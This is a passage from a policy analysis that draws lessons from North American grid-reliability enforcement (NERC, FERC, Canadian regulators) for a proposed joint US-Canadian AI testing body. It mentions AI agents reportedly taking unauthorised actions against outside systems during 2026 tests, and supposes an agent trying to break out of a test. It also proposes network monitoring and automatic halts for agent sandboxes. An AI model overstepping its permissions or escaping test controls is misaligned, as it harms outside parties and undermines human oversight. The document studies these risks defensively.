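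Test questions need protection even when they are harmless, because a developer could train its model on them. Suppose a model refuses 70 per cent of dangerous requests, and a test contains 100 of them. If 20 leak and the developer trains the model to refuse those 20 every time, the expected score rises to

20 + 0.7 × 80 = 76 per cent

although the model is no safer with requests it has not seen. The body would have to keep a reserve of unseen questions and replace any that leaked. It could share a small sample with outside researchers, who could then judge whether the test was any good.

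### What the public should learn

NERC's near-total secrecy about CIP violations would be a bad example for AI testing to follow. The public needs to know which model a test result describes, since hospitals and software companies cannot prepare for a model that hasn't been named. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's preference for openness, with exceptions for hazardous material, seems a better starting point.

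If testers find a way past the safeguards of a released model, the joint testing body should tell the developer and both governments at once and withhold the details until the developer has fixed the problem. A fixed limit of perhaps 90 days would stop a developer from delaying publication by leaving the problem unfixed. After that, the body could publish the finding without instructions for getting past the safeguards. If the model is open-weight, a fix cannot reach copies people have already downloaded, so the body would have to warn likely targets and give them time to strengthen their defences before publishing anything.

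Breaches of procedure are much simpler to handle. An attacker gains little from knowing that a developer released a model without running a required test, so the body should name the company promptly.

The body could also copy E-ISAC's separation from enforcement. A developer that noticed a model behaving strangely could then warn the others without giving the regulator evidence for a penalty. Anonymity would offer little protection. A utility's report is hard to trace among more than 1,900 organisations, but there are so few frontier developers that their staff could often guess which one had sent a report. A legal ban on using voluntary reports to impose penalties would protect developers better. FERC's 2016 order, which kept voluntary data out of the regulator's reach, supports this approach. The ban should not cover serious incidents that developers already have to report, because a company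 could then avoid punishment by reporting first to the sharing centre.

Canada would need its own way to receive and pass on these warnings, as Ontario has for electricity. The White House briefly kept new models from British testers with only a request to two companies. A Canadian centre that took reports directly from developers and Canadian users would be harder to cut off, though it would still depend on the United States for much of what it knew about unreleased models.

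### A security standard for the tests

In 2026 some AI agents took unauthorised actions against outside people and systems during tests, including one case reported by Country News, so test environments need a security standard. The body could follow the CIP standards and rate each test by the harm a failure could cause. An arithmetic test on a public model would rate low, while a test that gives an agent hacking tools, removes its safeguards and connects it to other computers would rate high no matter who ran it.

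A high-rated test should run on a separate network with no route to the internet unless it needs a connection to work. If it does, testers should list the sites the agent may reach and block the rest. They would also need background checks, limits on who can change the set-up, and a record of every change. Outside testing companies should meet the same requirements as the institutes, because one contractor's badly configured system can undo everyone else's precautions.

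Monitoring inside the network would matter as much as the boundary around it, for the same reason FERC required it on the grid. An AI standard should go further than CIP-003-11 and specify what happens after an alarm. An agent can act much faster than a person can read a log, so the system should stop the test automatically when the agent contacts an address that isn't on the permitted list. Staff could restart the test after finding out what happened. The body should then tell both governments within a day, even if the agent did no damage.

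An AI body would need to monitor tests rated low-risk as a group. Thousands of small tests might run at once, and agents that could do little alone might communicate or share a stolen password. NERC took years to strengthen protection for small sites that an attacker could strike together. The AI body could avoid that delay by rating the combined risk of all tests on the same computers, based on the agents, tools and network access they have between them.

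## Penalties

A utility that violates a NERC standard, including a cybersecurity standard, can be fined. Under section 215, the penalty must bear "a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take into account the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. The Regional Entities use NERC's Sanction Guidelines to turn those principles into a dollar amount, which is usually small.

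### How a fine is calculated

The calculation starts with the risk factor of the requirement and the severity of the breach. NERC's *Violation Risk Factors* defines a high-risk requirement as one whose violation could directly cause or contribute to instability, a cascade or the break-up of the grid. Severity has four levels, from lower to severe. Each combination of risk factor and severity has its own range for the base penalty. In the guidelines' original table, which dates from when the maximum was $1 million a day, the range was $1,000 to $3,000 for a slight breach of a lower-risk requirement and $20,000 to $1 million for a severe breach of a high-risk requirement.

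The Regional Entity picks a base amount within the range and then adjusts it. Similar violations in the past raise the fine, while self-reporting, cooperation and prompt repair lower it. If each adjustment is a share of the base amount B, the penalty is

P = B × (1 + h − s − c − r)

where h is the increase for past violations, and s, c and r are the credits for self-reporting, cooperation and repair.

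Suppose a utility has missed the maintenance dates for some of its relays. The requirement has a high risk factor and the breach is of moderate severity, so the original table gives a range of $8,000 to $300,000. Staff at the Regional Entity choose a base of $80,000. They add 25 per cent because the utility made the same mistake four years ago, then take off 25 per cent for self-reporting, 10 for cooperation and 15 for quick repairs. The fine comes to $60,000. If auditors had found the problem and the utility had earned none of the credits, it would have paid $100,000.

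The guidelines recommend a range for each adjustment, but staff can depart from it. According to ReliabilityFirst's *Considerations in Applying Credit in Penalty Assessments for an Entity's Cooperation* (2022), staff use professional judgment to keep the penalty in proportion to the violation. ReliabilityFirst values cooperation because it helps staff find the full extent of a violation and agree on an effective repair. The drawback is that two Regional Entities could fine companies differently for the same violation.

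The maximum legal penalty in 2025 was $1,584,648 per violation per day, and eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* still listed that figure in August 2026. The maximum normally rises with inflation every year, but Vought (2026) told federal agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data the law requires. If the utility's relays were 90 days overdue, the maximum penalty would be about $142.6 million, more than 2,000 times the fine in the example.

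Actual fines are far below that. *AEP, Springdale to Pay $180K in NERC Penalties* (Mann, 2026) reports that two utilities agreed to pay $180,000 to settle violations of standards, including those on protective relays. RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)* lists a $1.25 million settlement with Entergy, whose staff allegedly ignored several high-priority warnings, one of which led to some customers losing power, and a Texas settlement in which the power company Luminant paid nothing. Even the $10 million cybersecurity penalty of 2019 averaged less than $79,000 for each of its 127 violations.

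### From settlement to FERC

The Regional Entity's enforcement staff first establish the facts, partly by sending the company written questions. *Violation Trends and Compliance Enforcement Updates* explains that they then assess the risk the breach posed, review the planned repairs and the company's record, and choose how to resolve the case. If they want to impose a penalty, they usually negotiate a settlement.

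First and Faugust found that only 44 of the 1,025 violations NERC posted in its public spreadsheet format from 2011 to 2020 lacked a settlement. Companies have formally contested fewer than about a dozen cases before NERC. They may have accepted fines they thought were unfair, since a company contesting a $60,000 penalty could easily spend more than that on lawyers.

NERC then files a notice of penalty with FERC. The notice identifies the company and the requirement, sets out the facts and the penalty, and includes the record of the case. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review, and FERC can also start one itself. If neither happens, the penalty takes effect. NERC usually files these notices in monthly batches, and FERC reads them and announces which ones it will not review further.

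FERC had planned to receive settlements for information only. In 2008 it decided to review them like any other penalty, because it thought it unreasonable to treat them separately. This added a lot of work, since nearly every case ended in a settlement. FERC said it would consider how serious the violation was, what risk or harm it caused, and whether the penalty was consistent with others and would improve compliance. It let the first 37 penalties stand but saw "substantial room for improvement" in the files. From then on, it wanted to know how many days each violation had lasted, how the facts related to each penalty factor, and whether anyone had checked the repairs.

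By 2025 FERC had fully re-examined the evidence in only one case, a $52,000 penalty that it upheld in 2015. It had also reviewed a handful of cases in which the parties accepted the facts but disagreed about the law. Although it reopens few cases, FERC reads every batch that NERC sends, and NERC and the Regional Entities prepare their cases knowing that FERC can reopen any of them.

FERC can also penalise a company without waiting for NERC. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* (2025) records a $350,000 penalty against the city-owned Los Angeles Department of Water and Power for breaking NERC's rules on giving auditors information. Mondaq, which calls the penalty rare, reports that the utility provided false information in an audit and must now send FERC compliance reports for several years. Violations like this deserve more attention than their number alone would justify, because auditors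 and regulators depend on companies to supply most of the evidence.

### The lighter tracks

The early rules required so much paperwork for each violation that cases piled up. In October 2009 NERC sent FERC a single filing covering 564 violations by 140 companies. NERC described the violations as older and relatively minor, and proposed no fine for 541 of them. The other 23 carried fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for eight companies. The fines totaled $91,000, or about $161 per violation across all 564.

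FERC accepted the filing a month later. It agreed that the length of a file should depend on how complex and important the violation was. It later suggested that NERC handle minor cases more like parking or speeding tickets.

NERC tried several shorter formats. In early 2011 it introduced a citation that took up a few lines in a spreadsheet, but used it only for violations of requirements with a lower or medium risk factor. It abandoned the format that August because too few cases qualified. A violation that endangered nothing, such as testing one relay a day late, might have been excluded because the requirement itself was rated high-risk.

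A month later NERC proposed a format called Find, Fix, Track and Report, whose use depends on the risk the actual breach posed. It submitted 117 cases as examples. FERC accepted the idea in March 2012, provided that NERC set clear criteria, published the cases and verified the repairs. FERC later extended the format to some moderate-risk violations, but it refused to drop the requirement that a senior company officer attest to the repairs.

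The compliance exception, which FERC accepted in 2015, is lighter still. The Regional Entities now have four main ways to resolve a case:

| Track | Typical use | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal-risk violations | No fine, and the violation does not count as history when setting later fines |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal-risk and some moderate-risk violations | No fine, but the company must make repairs |
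| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | Cases that need only a short record | Usually a settlement, with or without a fine |
| Full notice of penalty | More serious or complex cases | Usually a settlement, often with a fine |

Mondaq's *NERC Issues First Annual Report on Compliance Program* says that the Regional Entities resolved nearly 70 per cent of minimal-risk cases as compliance exceptions in 2015. This probably saves a great deal of work, though some companies may stop worrying about small violations.

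The lighter tracks did not eliminate delays. The average age of a violation fell only from 11.86 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013. Clearing older cases was still a priority for 2025, according to NAES, a power plant services company. RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026) reports that the backlog fell by nearly half that year. Five cybersecurity standards accounted for more than 800 violations in 2025. The relay maintenance standard, the most frequently violated operations and planning standard, accounted for 89.

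### Canadian ceilings and public owners

FERC's ceiling does not apply in Canada, where each province has its own powers. The Energy and Mines Ministers’ Conference gave these maximums in 2015, in Canadian dollars:

| Province | Who decides | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | A division of the IESO, the grid operator | $1 million per occurrence for each breach |
| Alberta | Market Surveillance Administrator or, for larger penalties, Alberta Utilities Commission | $1 million per day |
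| British Columbia | British Columbia Utilities Commission | $1 million per day, in extreme cases |
| Québec | Régie de l'énergie | $500,000 per day |

How regulators count violations can matter more than the stated maximum penalty. A 30-day breach could cost a company up to US$47.5 million in the United States, $30 million in Alberta and $15 million in Québec. In Ontario, the limit would be $1 million if the IESO treated the breach as one occurrence.

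Canadian regulators can also give orders. The IESO can tell a company to stop whatever is causing the violation, do what is necessary to comply, or keep better records. In Québec, the Régie de l’énergie can order a repair plan, require immediate corrections if a violation seriously threatens the grid, or set conditions on some of a company's activities. It also publishes the name of every company it finds in violation, so a company that violates a cybersecurity standard could remain anonymous in New York but not in Québec. The Régie confirmed its $500,000 limit on penalties in January 2025.

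Fines work differently when the public owns the utility. The $350,000 that Los Angeles must pay comes to less than ten cents per resident, and the city has no private shareholders to bear any of the cost. Hydro-Québec belongs to the province, so a fine from the Régie would mostly move money from one public account to another. In Ontario, a division of the IESO could find the IESO itself in breach, and the IESO would presumably have to recover any fine from the companies that pay its fees.

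Public owners have less reason than private ones to care about the money they lose to a fine, though a fine may still embarrass managers or draw a politician's attention. Publishing the violation and ordering repairs are probably more useful, and the years of reports that Los Angeles must send to FERC may do more good than its fine.

### Deterring a frontier developer

A fixed daily ceiling on fines would affect frontier developers unevenly. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the California and New York laws, takes in about $1.37 million a day, which is less than a fine at FERC's ceiling. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, which takes in about $137 million a day, the same fine would be just over 1 per cent of daily revenue.

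Fines also have to outweigh what a developer gains by breaking the rules. Let G be that gain, and q the chance that regulators discover the breach. If money were the only consideration, a fine F would deter the developer only if

F > G / q

Suppose a required test takes four weeks and the developer expects the new model to earn $10 million a day in profit. Skipping the test would bring in up to $280 million. FERC's maximum penalty for a single violation lasting those 28 days would be $44.4 million, so the developer could gain far more than it lost even if it were certain to be fined. If regulators had a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $560 million to deter the developer.

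A fine based on worldwide turnover, as in the EU, could be large enough. A fine of 3 per cent would be $1.5 billion for a developer with turnover of $50 billion, but only $300 million for one with turnover of $10 billion. The smaller fine would not be enough in this example unless regulators were almost certain to discover the breach.

Utilities have weaker reasons than AI developers to break the rules deliberately. They can often recover the cost of reasonable maintenance through regulated electricity rates, and most of their violations seem to come from neglect or poor records. Missing a relay test saves a utility some wages but doesn't win it customers from a rival, whereas a developer that skips a test might reach the market first. We can therefore learn little from the fines that are adequate for the grid about what would be adequate for AI.

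Developers have other reasons to follow the rules. Banks, hospitals and government departments might refuse to buy a model that had missed a safety test, and some employees might leave. These pressures would reduce the fine needed to deter breaches, but they depend on people outside the company learning about the breach.

### Credit for coming forward

Credit for self-reporting works best when the regulator would probably have found the violation anyway. Suppose a company would pay F if auditors found the breach and (1 − k)F if it reported the breach first, where k is the credit. Reporting is cheaper if (1 − k)F is less than qF, which means

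k > 1 − q

In the relay example, the utility's credits cut its fine by 40 per cent, from $100,000 to $60,000. Reporting would then be worthwhile if auditors had more than a 60 per cent chance of finding the problem. A sample of 30 relays gives them a 79 per cent chance when 5 per cent of the relays are overdue, so the utility should report.

An AI incident may leave much less for outsiders to find. If an agent tried to break out of a test and only a few employees saw the logs, the regulator's chance of learning about it might be 10 per cent. A joint body would then have to waive more than 90 per cent of the fine to give the developer a financial reason to report.

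FERC already does something similar in its wider enforcement work, which also covers energy markets. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, all 153 self-reported matters disclosed in FERC's 2025 enforcement report ended without a penalty. None of FERC's public settlements that year began with a self-report. These figures show that a regulator can be lenient towards companies that come forward. They are weaker evidence about serious AI incidents, which are much more embarrassing to admit than most of the 153 cases, which involved late or missing filings or breaches of tariffs (a company's published rates and terms).

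A developer that reports a serious incident could lose customers, face lawsuits or have to delay its next model, and a regulator cannot waive those consequences. Credit for self-reporting would probably encourage developers to report faulty tests and near misses, and the joint body should waive fines for these if the developer reports them within a few days. The two governments should require developers to report serious incidents and set a separate, much heavier penalty for hiding them.

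If reporting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in fines and lost business, and the chance of discovery were 10 per cent, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $200 million to deter it. At a 50 per cent chance, the threshold would fall to $40 million. It would therefore be worth spending money to uncover incidents, such as by protecting employees who report them, requiring developers to keep logs, and auditing those logs without notice. Fines like the one in Los Angeles would be far too low for a large developer that had lied to testers.

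### Repair orders and halts

Stopping a release until the developer has run the required tests would often work better than a fine. In the earlier example, the developer gained $280 million by launching four weeks early, a gain that would disappear if it had to wait for the test. A halt also costs more when the model is worth more, so a small developer would lose less than a large one without anyone having to calculate a penalty.

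A halt prevents harm only if the authorities know about the missing test before the launch. The two governments could require a certificate from the joint body for every covered release. Anyone could then check whether a model had one, and a developer that launched without it would almost certainly face consequences. Certificates would not help with models that a company uses only internally. The body would have to find those through audits and employee reports.

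Grid regulators have to be much more careful about ordering halts than AI regulators would. Shutting down a power station because its owner missed a maintenance date could cause the shortage that the standards are meant to prevent. Most AI releases can wait a few weeks without comparable harm, though a delay can still do some harm, since a new model might help software companies find security flaws before attackers do.

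Once a model is in use, the right response depends on who controls it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can block a dangerous function, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, a repair order cannot reach the copies that people have downloaded. A joint body might choose its sanctions like this:

| Breach | First response | Fine |
|---|---|---|
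| A small gap in the records of a sound test | Correct the record and publish the violation | None |
| A required test not done before the planned release | Stop the release until the test is complete | None if the developer cooperates |
| An untested model released on the developer's servers | Suspend risky functions, or the whole model, during the test | A share of worldwide revenue |
| An untested model released with open weights | Order hosting sites to remove it and warn likely targets | A larger share |
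| False test records or a hidden incident | Send in outside monitors and check the next release in full | The largest share |

A repair order should name a result that testers can check, such as blocking a particular attack in at least 99 of 100 fresh attempts. An order to "improve the safeguards" would lead to an argument about whether the developer had done enough. Testers would also need to try variations of the attack, so that the developer didn't fix only the example they had given it.

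Halts could do serious damage if the body got its facts wrong. In the institutes' joint exercises, faulty software and different methods changed the scores, and a similar error could keep a harmless model off the market. An official might also use a halt to help a competitor or put political pressure on a developer. The body should give written reasons for each halt, which should expire after about 14 days unless the body renews it. A developer should be able to appeal within that time, but the halt should stay in force until the appeal panel decides. A fine can wait for the appeal, because collecting it a month later puts no one at greater risk.

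The Regional Entities' year-long cases would be too slow for this work. The body would need a small team that could decide within days whether to order a halt, while other staff prepared the slower case for a fine. Handling minor gaps in the records on lighter tracks would save that team time.

### Which government acts

The joint body could find the facts and recommend a sanction, as the NPCC does in Québec, but the two governments would have to impose it. An MOU between two AI institutes would not let either of them fine a company or stop a product. Both countries would need to pass laws granting those powers.

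The two governments' powers would be unequal in practice. The US government could order an American developer to delay a release everywhere, while the Canadian government could stop the company from offering the model in Canada but would have difficulty stopping its release elsewhere. A fine based on worldwide revenue would give Canada more influence, but only over a developer that had assets in Canada or wanted to keep doing business there.

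Both governments might also fine a developer for the same breach. The agreement could let the developer's home government act first and require the other to deduct what the company had already paid. If an American developer had paid a $100 million fine at home and Canadian law called for $150 million, Canada could collect only the remaining $50 million. Orders to halt use of a model would not need a similar rule, since each would apply only in the country that issued it.

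The greater risk is that the home government does nothing. It may want its own companies to stay ahead, or it may use the developer's models in its own security agencies. Under FERC's 30-day window, a penalty takes effect if FERC does not act. The joint body's recommended fine could similarly become binding after 30 days unless the home government rejected or changed it in writing. A halt would have to work faster, so it could take effect in both countries as soon as the body issued it. Either government could then lift it in its own territory by publishing its reasons.

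## What twenty years of results show

No blackout on the scale of 2003 has hit North America since the first reliability standards became binding in 2007. This is the simplest evidence that the standards, audits and penalties work. However, a smaller cascade in September 2011 cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California. In the deadliest power failure of the period, in Texas in February 2021, the outages came from operators deliberately cutting people off, not from a cascade. Power stations had failed in the cold and could not meet demand.

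### The problems behind the 2003 blackout

In Ohio in 2003, lines touched trees, a control room lost its alarms, and a relay disconnected a line that had no fault. NERC now collects data on all three problems.

A misoperation occurs when protective equipment disconnects a sound line or fails to disconnect a faulty one. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 1,085 misoperations in 2024, the fewest in five years, although the equipment operated more often than in any of the previous four years. It also reports the hours in which operators deliberately cut off customers, and a daily severity index that combines losses of generation, transmission and customer supply.

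| Measure | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations of protective equipment | 18,296 | 17,454 | 17,809 | 17,871 | 19,370 |
| Misoperations | 1,170 | 1,172 | 1,154 | 1,118 | 1,085 |
| Misoperations as a share of operations | 6.4% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Hours of deliberate cuts | 22 | 71 | 56.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average daily severity score | 1.31 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

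Control rooms also seem to cope better when their software fails. In 2024, companies reported 42 significant failures of the systems that operators use to monitor the grid, up from 33 the year before, but the five-year trend was downward. None of the 42 led to the loss of a power station or a line, and no customers lost power as a result. Trees are still a problem, and on the worst days of 2024 vegetation was the second-largest cause of transmission outages, although it affected only about a sixth as much capacity as the weather did directly. A hurricane probably blew some of those trees onto a line from outside the strip the owner has to keep clear.

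The results for 2025 are mixed. Breakdowns put 9.2 per cent of conventional generation out of action, and Utility Dive reports that the rate had rarely exceeded 8 per cent before. Many large coal units are more than 40 years old, and their owners now start and stop them far more often than the designers intended. But conventional power stations performed better in the hardest winter week of 2025, according to the American Public Power Association, and NERC partly credits work to protect them from the cold.

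### The winter storms of 2021 and 2022

Winter Storm Uri brought extreme cold to Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021. Water lines at power stations froze, and ice built up on wind turbines. Gas wells and pipelines also stopped, some because they had lost electricity, so power stations ran short of fuel. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024) attributes 53 per cent of the lost generation directly to the cold.

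The Texas grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles per second for more than four minutes. Nine minutes below that level would have brought down the whole grid, and restarting it could have taken weeks. Operators prevented this by cutting off customers in the largest controlled blackout in American history. At least 246 people died in Texas, most of them because they had lost power, and estimates of the economic damage run from $80 billion to $130 billion. The operators' emergency action is much easier to defend than the earlier failure to prepare power stations for the cold.

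Winter Storm Elliott followed in December 2022. On NERC's index, the loss of generation on 23 December was worse than on the worst day in 2021, scoring 8.17 compared with 5.54. The score for lost customer supply was much lower, at 2.26 compared with 19.77. Standards may have had little to do with that difference. Most of the areas Elliott hit belonged to the large eastern grid and could import power from elsewhere, whereas Texas has deliberately kept few links to other grids.

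NERC had known about the danger for a decade before Uri:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Cold weather causes outages in the south-west. NERC issues guidelines and starts work on a standard. |
| 2013 | A NERC committee ranks extreme weather as a low priority, and NERC drops the standard. |
| 2014 | Cold weather disrupts the grid again. NERC relies on guidelines and training. |
| 2018 | Cold weather disrupts the grid a third time. NERC later starts a new standards project. |
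| February 2021 | Winter Storm Uri |
| June 2021 | NERC files its first cold-weather standards. |
| August 2021 | FERC approves them. |
| December 2022 | Winter Storm Elliott |
| April 2023 | The first standards take effect. |

More than ten years passed between the first event, in 2011, and an approved standard, and about twelve before companies had to comply. The FERC lawyers First and Faugust call the decision to drop the first project "perhaps one of the most regrettable missteps" in NERC's history as the standards body. The committee had concluded that the 2011 event had only isolated effects and that guidelines were enough. In 2019, a third of the power station owners and operators in a survey still had no winter preparations in place, which is some of the best evidence in the record that advice alone does not work.

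The first binding standards required owners only to write a plan for cold weather, inspect their equipment every year and train their staff. A second set, which FERC approved in February 2023, required them to fix equipment that could not withstand specified temperatures. NERC had proposed giving existing power stations five years to install cold-weather protection, and had set no deadline for some repairs. FERC told NERC to shorten the five-year period and add the missing deadline. It also objected that owners could declare themselves exempt for technical or commercial reasons without anyone checking.

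Two large winter storms in January 2024 were an early test of the measures adopted after Uri and Elliott. They brought record low temperatures to parts of the continent, and the cold led grid operators to declare five emergencies of the highest level, but no operator had to cut off customers. NERC concludes that the measures have proved effective. They probably helped, but the north-west was also able to import an average of 4,900 megawatts through the five days of one storm because the cold had spared the region to its south.

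Even a perfect NERC standard would not have addressed some causes of the Texas disaster. NERC and FERC have no authority over gas wells, and Texas set its own rules for protecting them only in August 2022. A binding standard in 2013 would probably have kept more power stations running in 2021, but nobody can say how many of the 246 deaths it would have prevented.

### Does self-regulation favour the incumbents?

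The law professors Macey, Welton and Wiseman think delays like this come from the way the regime is built. They accept that NERC has been "reasonably successful" at keeping the grid reliable, but argue that self-regulation suited an industry of regulated monopolies and no longer suits today's industry.

A monopoly utility could recover the cost of a safer power station from its customers, plus a profit. It also had good reason to watch its neighbours. Competition weakened both incentives. Independent companies generated 46.9 per cent of American electricity in 2022. If such a company spends money on winter protection, it raises its costs and may sell less power as a result. Some owners raised much the same problem when they asked FERC to ensure they could recover the cost of meeting the cold-weather standards. FERC replied that this was a matter for other proceedings.

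Macey and colleagues also argue that large utilities use their influence over NERC to slow changes that would help their competitors. A large utility can vote in several segments of the ballot, while a solar company usually votes in one. NERC also gets most of the data for its reliability assessments from Regional Entities in which the same utilities are often powerful, and the other experts who review the data come from the industry too.

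Neutral standards can also help incumbents in ways NERC did not intend. In 2014 NERC certified a separate balancing area for Michigan's Upper Peninsula at the request of a utility, Wisconsin Electric. Closing one of the company's coal plants would then have put the new area in breach of NERC's frequency standards, so the company became entitled to charge other utilities for keeping two coal plants open. Macey and colleagues do not think NERC meant to favour coal. They suspect that its standards also help incumbents build power lines, because a utility in the mid-Atlantic region can avoid regional planning and competition if it needs a local line to meet a NERC standard, but they admit that their evidence for this is circumstantial.

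Part of their case is that NERC is out of step with government plans to cut carbon emissions. Congress never gave NERC that goal, and section 215 covers only reliability. A reader who doesn't share the goal can discount this criticism. The delays over winter protection and solar inverters are harder to dismiss, because both made the grid less reliable.

First and Faugust, writing in a personal capacity, view the same history more favourably. They say the system can remedy delays because FERC steps in when NERC and the industry fail to act. FERC ordered standards on solar storms, physical attacks and supplier risks without waiting for NERC to propose them. In 2023 it ordered a standard on planning the transmission network for extreme heat and cold, gave NERC 18 months to write it, and approved the standard in February 2025.

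The solar-storm standards have since had a partial test. A solar storm can drive stray currents through power lines and damage transformers, and one blacked out Québec in March 1989. FERC ordered the standards in 2013 and approved the first, on operating procedures, in 2014. In May 2024 the strongest solar storm in over two decades reached the Earth. Operators received early warning and followed their procedures, and the grid remained stable, but the storm was much weaker than the one in 1989.

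FERC's remedy works only when FERC uses it, and in the cold-weather case it also waited. Macey and colleagues report that FERC repeatedly recommended mandatory standards, but it could have ordered one at any time in that decade and did not. Its deadlines have not always produced quick results either. In March 2010 it gave NERC six months to submit a standard on frequency response, but the standard was not approved until January 2014.

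The two articles also disagree about when work on cold-weather standards began. Macey and colleagues say that NERC started writing them only after Winter Storm Uri hit Texas. First and Faugust say the work began after the 2018 event, which fits better with NERC filing its first standards just four months after Uri. Their evidence supports the conclusion that federal orders have corrected many delays after the fact, but it does not show that the regime detects new dangers in time. First and Faugust themselves say it "remains to be seen" whether NERC's latest procedural changes will be enough.

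Macey and colleagues want FERC to write the standards, with NERC as its adviser. A milder option would reserve perhaps a third of the seats on NERC's board for representatives of the public and have an independent committee review NERC's performance. Having FERC write the standards would cause trouble in Canada, where provinces accept NERC partly because it is not an arm of the American government. Macey and colleagues suggest new agreements in which the provinces copy FERC's standards but reject its authority. That might work, although a province would find it harder to defend rules written in Washington than rules Canadians had helped to write. For a joint AI body, this is a strong reason to add government deadlines and outside reviewers to a shared organisation rather than let one country's regulator draft the rules.

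### Why the effect is hard to prove

Nobody can compare today's grid with an identical one that kept voluntary rules. The standards became binding across the United States at the same time, and utilities were also buying better relays, software and weather forecasts. Québec adopted the standards eight years later, but its direct-current links make it a poor comparison. NERC's series in the table above begins in 2020, long after the change, so it can show whether relays are improving but not how much of any improvement came from making the rules mandatory.

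Rare events make the problem worse. If large blackouts happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of having none in T years is

P = e^(−λT)

The absence of a large cross-border blackout since 2007 is weak evidence that the standards work. The two largest, in 1965 and 2003, were 38 years apart, which suggests a rate of about one every 20 years. At that rate, the chance of none in the 19 years since 2007 would be about 39 per cent even if the standards had achieved nothing. It would take about 60 years without a large blackout to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. The estimated rate is probably too high, because the period it covers starts and ends with a blackout, and a lower rate would make the clean record even weaker evidence.

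The same facts can also support opposite conclusions. Between 2009 and 2014, severe weather caused at least eight of the ten worst disruptions to the bulk power system. This could mean that the standards had largely solved the problem of careless operators and untrimmed trees, or that NERC was still writing rules to prevent a repeat of the last blackout even though the main danger had changed. Both are probably true to some extent.

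Average severity scores can hide the worst events. The 2021 average was only 14 per cent higher than the 2023 average, although hundreds of people died in 2021 and operators did not have to cut off anyone in 2023. NERC therefore also publishes the scores of the worst days. The highest score in the five years to 2024 was 26.09, on 15 February 2021, and only five days in that period scored more than 5.

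Misoperation rates can also make performance look worse or better than it is. In the north-east, misoperations rose from 7.4 per cent of operations in 2020 to 12.3 per cent in 2024, partly because the equipment had to operate less often, which is good, and partly because one company changed how it reported. In the west, the overall rate was a low 4.3 per cent at the end of 2025, so WECC, the Regional Entity there, marked its indicator green. But there were more misoperations of a particularly harmful kind than in a typical quarter.

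Some published figures may be wrong. NERC's report gives 828.1 gigawatt-hours as the energy that customers went without in 2020 because of supply emergencies, and 22 hours of deliberate cuts. The energy figure is probably a mistake. It would mean an average cut of about 37,600 megawatts, more than twice the average for 2021, the year of the Texas disaster, yet the worst day of 2020 scored only 4.05 on the severity index.

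Counting blackouts also misses the times a grid came close to failing. In the summer of 2022, California avoided blackouts during a heatwave partly because the grid operator sent messages asking people to use less power, which cut demand by up to 1,500 megawatts. Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for NERC, said that many measures of the grid were strong but that close calls such as Winter Storm Fern still needed attention.

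FERC found the benefit of one enforcement reform hard to gauge in 2014, and ten years later it was still asking NERC for better measures. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC's 2026 recommendations include developing measurable indicators of power station performance. Such indicators would have been far more useful if NERC had started collecting them before the standards took effect.

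### What an AI testing body should measure

A joint AI body would also be judged by rare events. Five years without a catastrophic AI attack would be weak evidence that its tests worked, and one attack would not prove them useless. The body therefore needs measures that produce results within months, and it should start collecting them before its protocols become binding.

The most important measure would be how much of a model's ability the testing body misses. Suppose its testers find that a model completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks before release, and three months later outside researchers get it to complete 45 per cent. The 25-point gap would suggest that the official test was too weak. Some of the gap might come from tools that did not exist at the time of the official test, so the body should repeat the outside test with the tools its own testers had. If the gap shrinks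 from one release to the next, the testing is getting better.

The body should also check the models that its short screening test clears. It could choose some of them at random for a full evaluation. If it evaluated n cleared models and found none to be dangerous, it could be 95 per cent confident that the share of dangerous models among all those it had cleared was below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is about 14 per cent for 20 models and about 5 per cent for 60. A small sample would therefore give little reassurance, but even one dangerous model among the first 20 would show that the screening test needed improvement.

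Auditors need testing too. Staff could plant errors in a set of test logs, such as missing runs or a broken tool, and count how many the auditors find. An auditor who finds 12 of 20 planted errors is presumably missing many real ones. The result would also help governments set penalties, because the fine needed to deter a breach depends on the chance of detecting it.

For each new danger, the body should publish when the first credible warning appeared, when it first advised developers, and when any binding rule was adopted and took effect. It should also check how many developers follow the advice. If, for example, a tenth of them had not acted after six months, the body could be required to propose a binding rule or explain publicly why none was needed. Under such a requirement, NERC would have had to reconsider its cold-weather guidelines long before the 2019 survey.

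A rise in incident reports after a new reporting system opens may only mean that developers are being more honest. The body should count near misses separately from actual harm and report both relative to how much people use the models. It should also describe the worst cases individually, because many harmless glitches could lower the average severity even in a year with a disaster.

The grid's rules never had a comparison group, but some AI rules could. The body could introduce a new check for lower-risk models in two stages and choose by lot which models go first. It would then count how many models in each group were found to have a serious weakness within 90 days of release. With 100 models in each group, a drop from 20 weak models to 10 would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The trial would have to leave out the few most capable models, because delaying their tests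 would be too dangerous.

The body should also record how many days its tests add to each release, how often it stops a model that proves harmless, and how much developers of different sizes spend on compliance. If a small developer spends 5 per cent of its revenue on the tests and a large one 0.01 per cent, the rules may be protecting the large one from competition. These records would provide firmer evidence of whether the rules favour incumbents than the circumstantial evidence against the utilities.

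The developers and the joint body's managers should not make the final judgment on these figures. NERC writes the main annual assessment of its own success, largely from data the industry supplies. For the joint body, a government audit office from each country could instead check the data and publish its own conclusions. Outside researchers should also get the data, with hazardous details removed, because they may notice a mistake like the 2020 energy figure.

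## Proposals to copy such bodies for AI, and where the comparison fails

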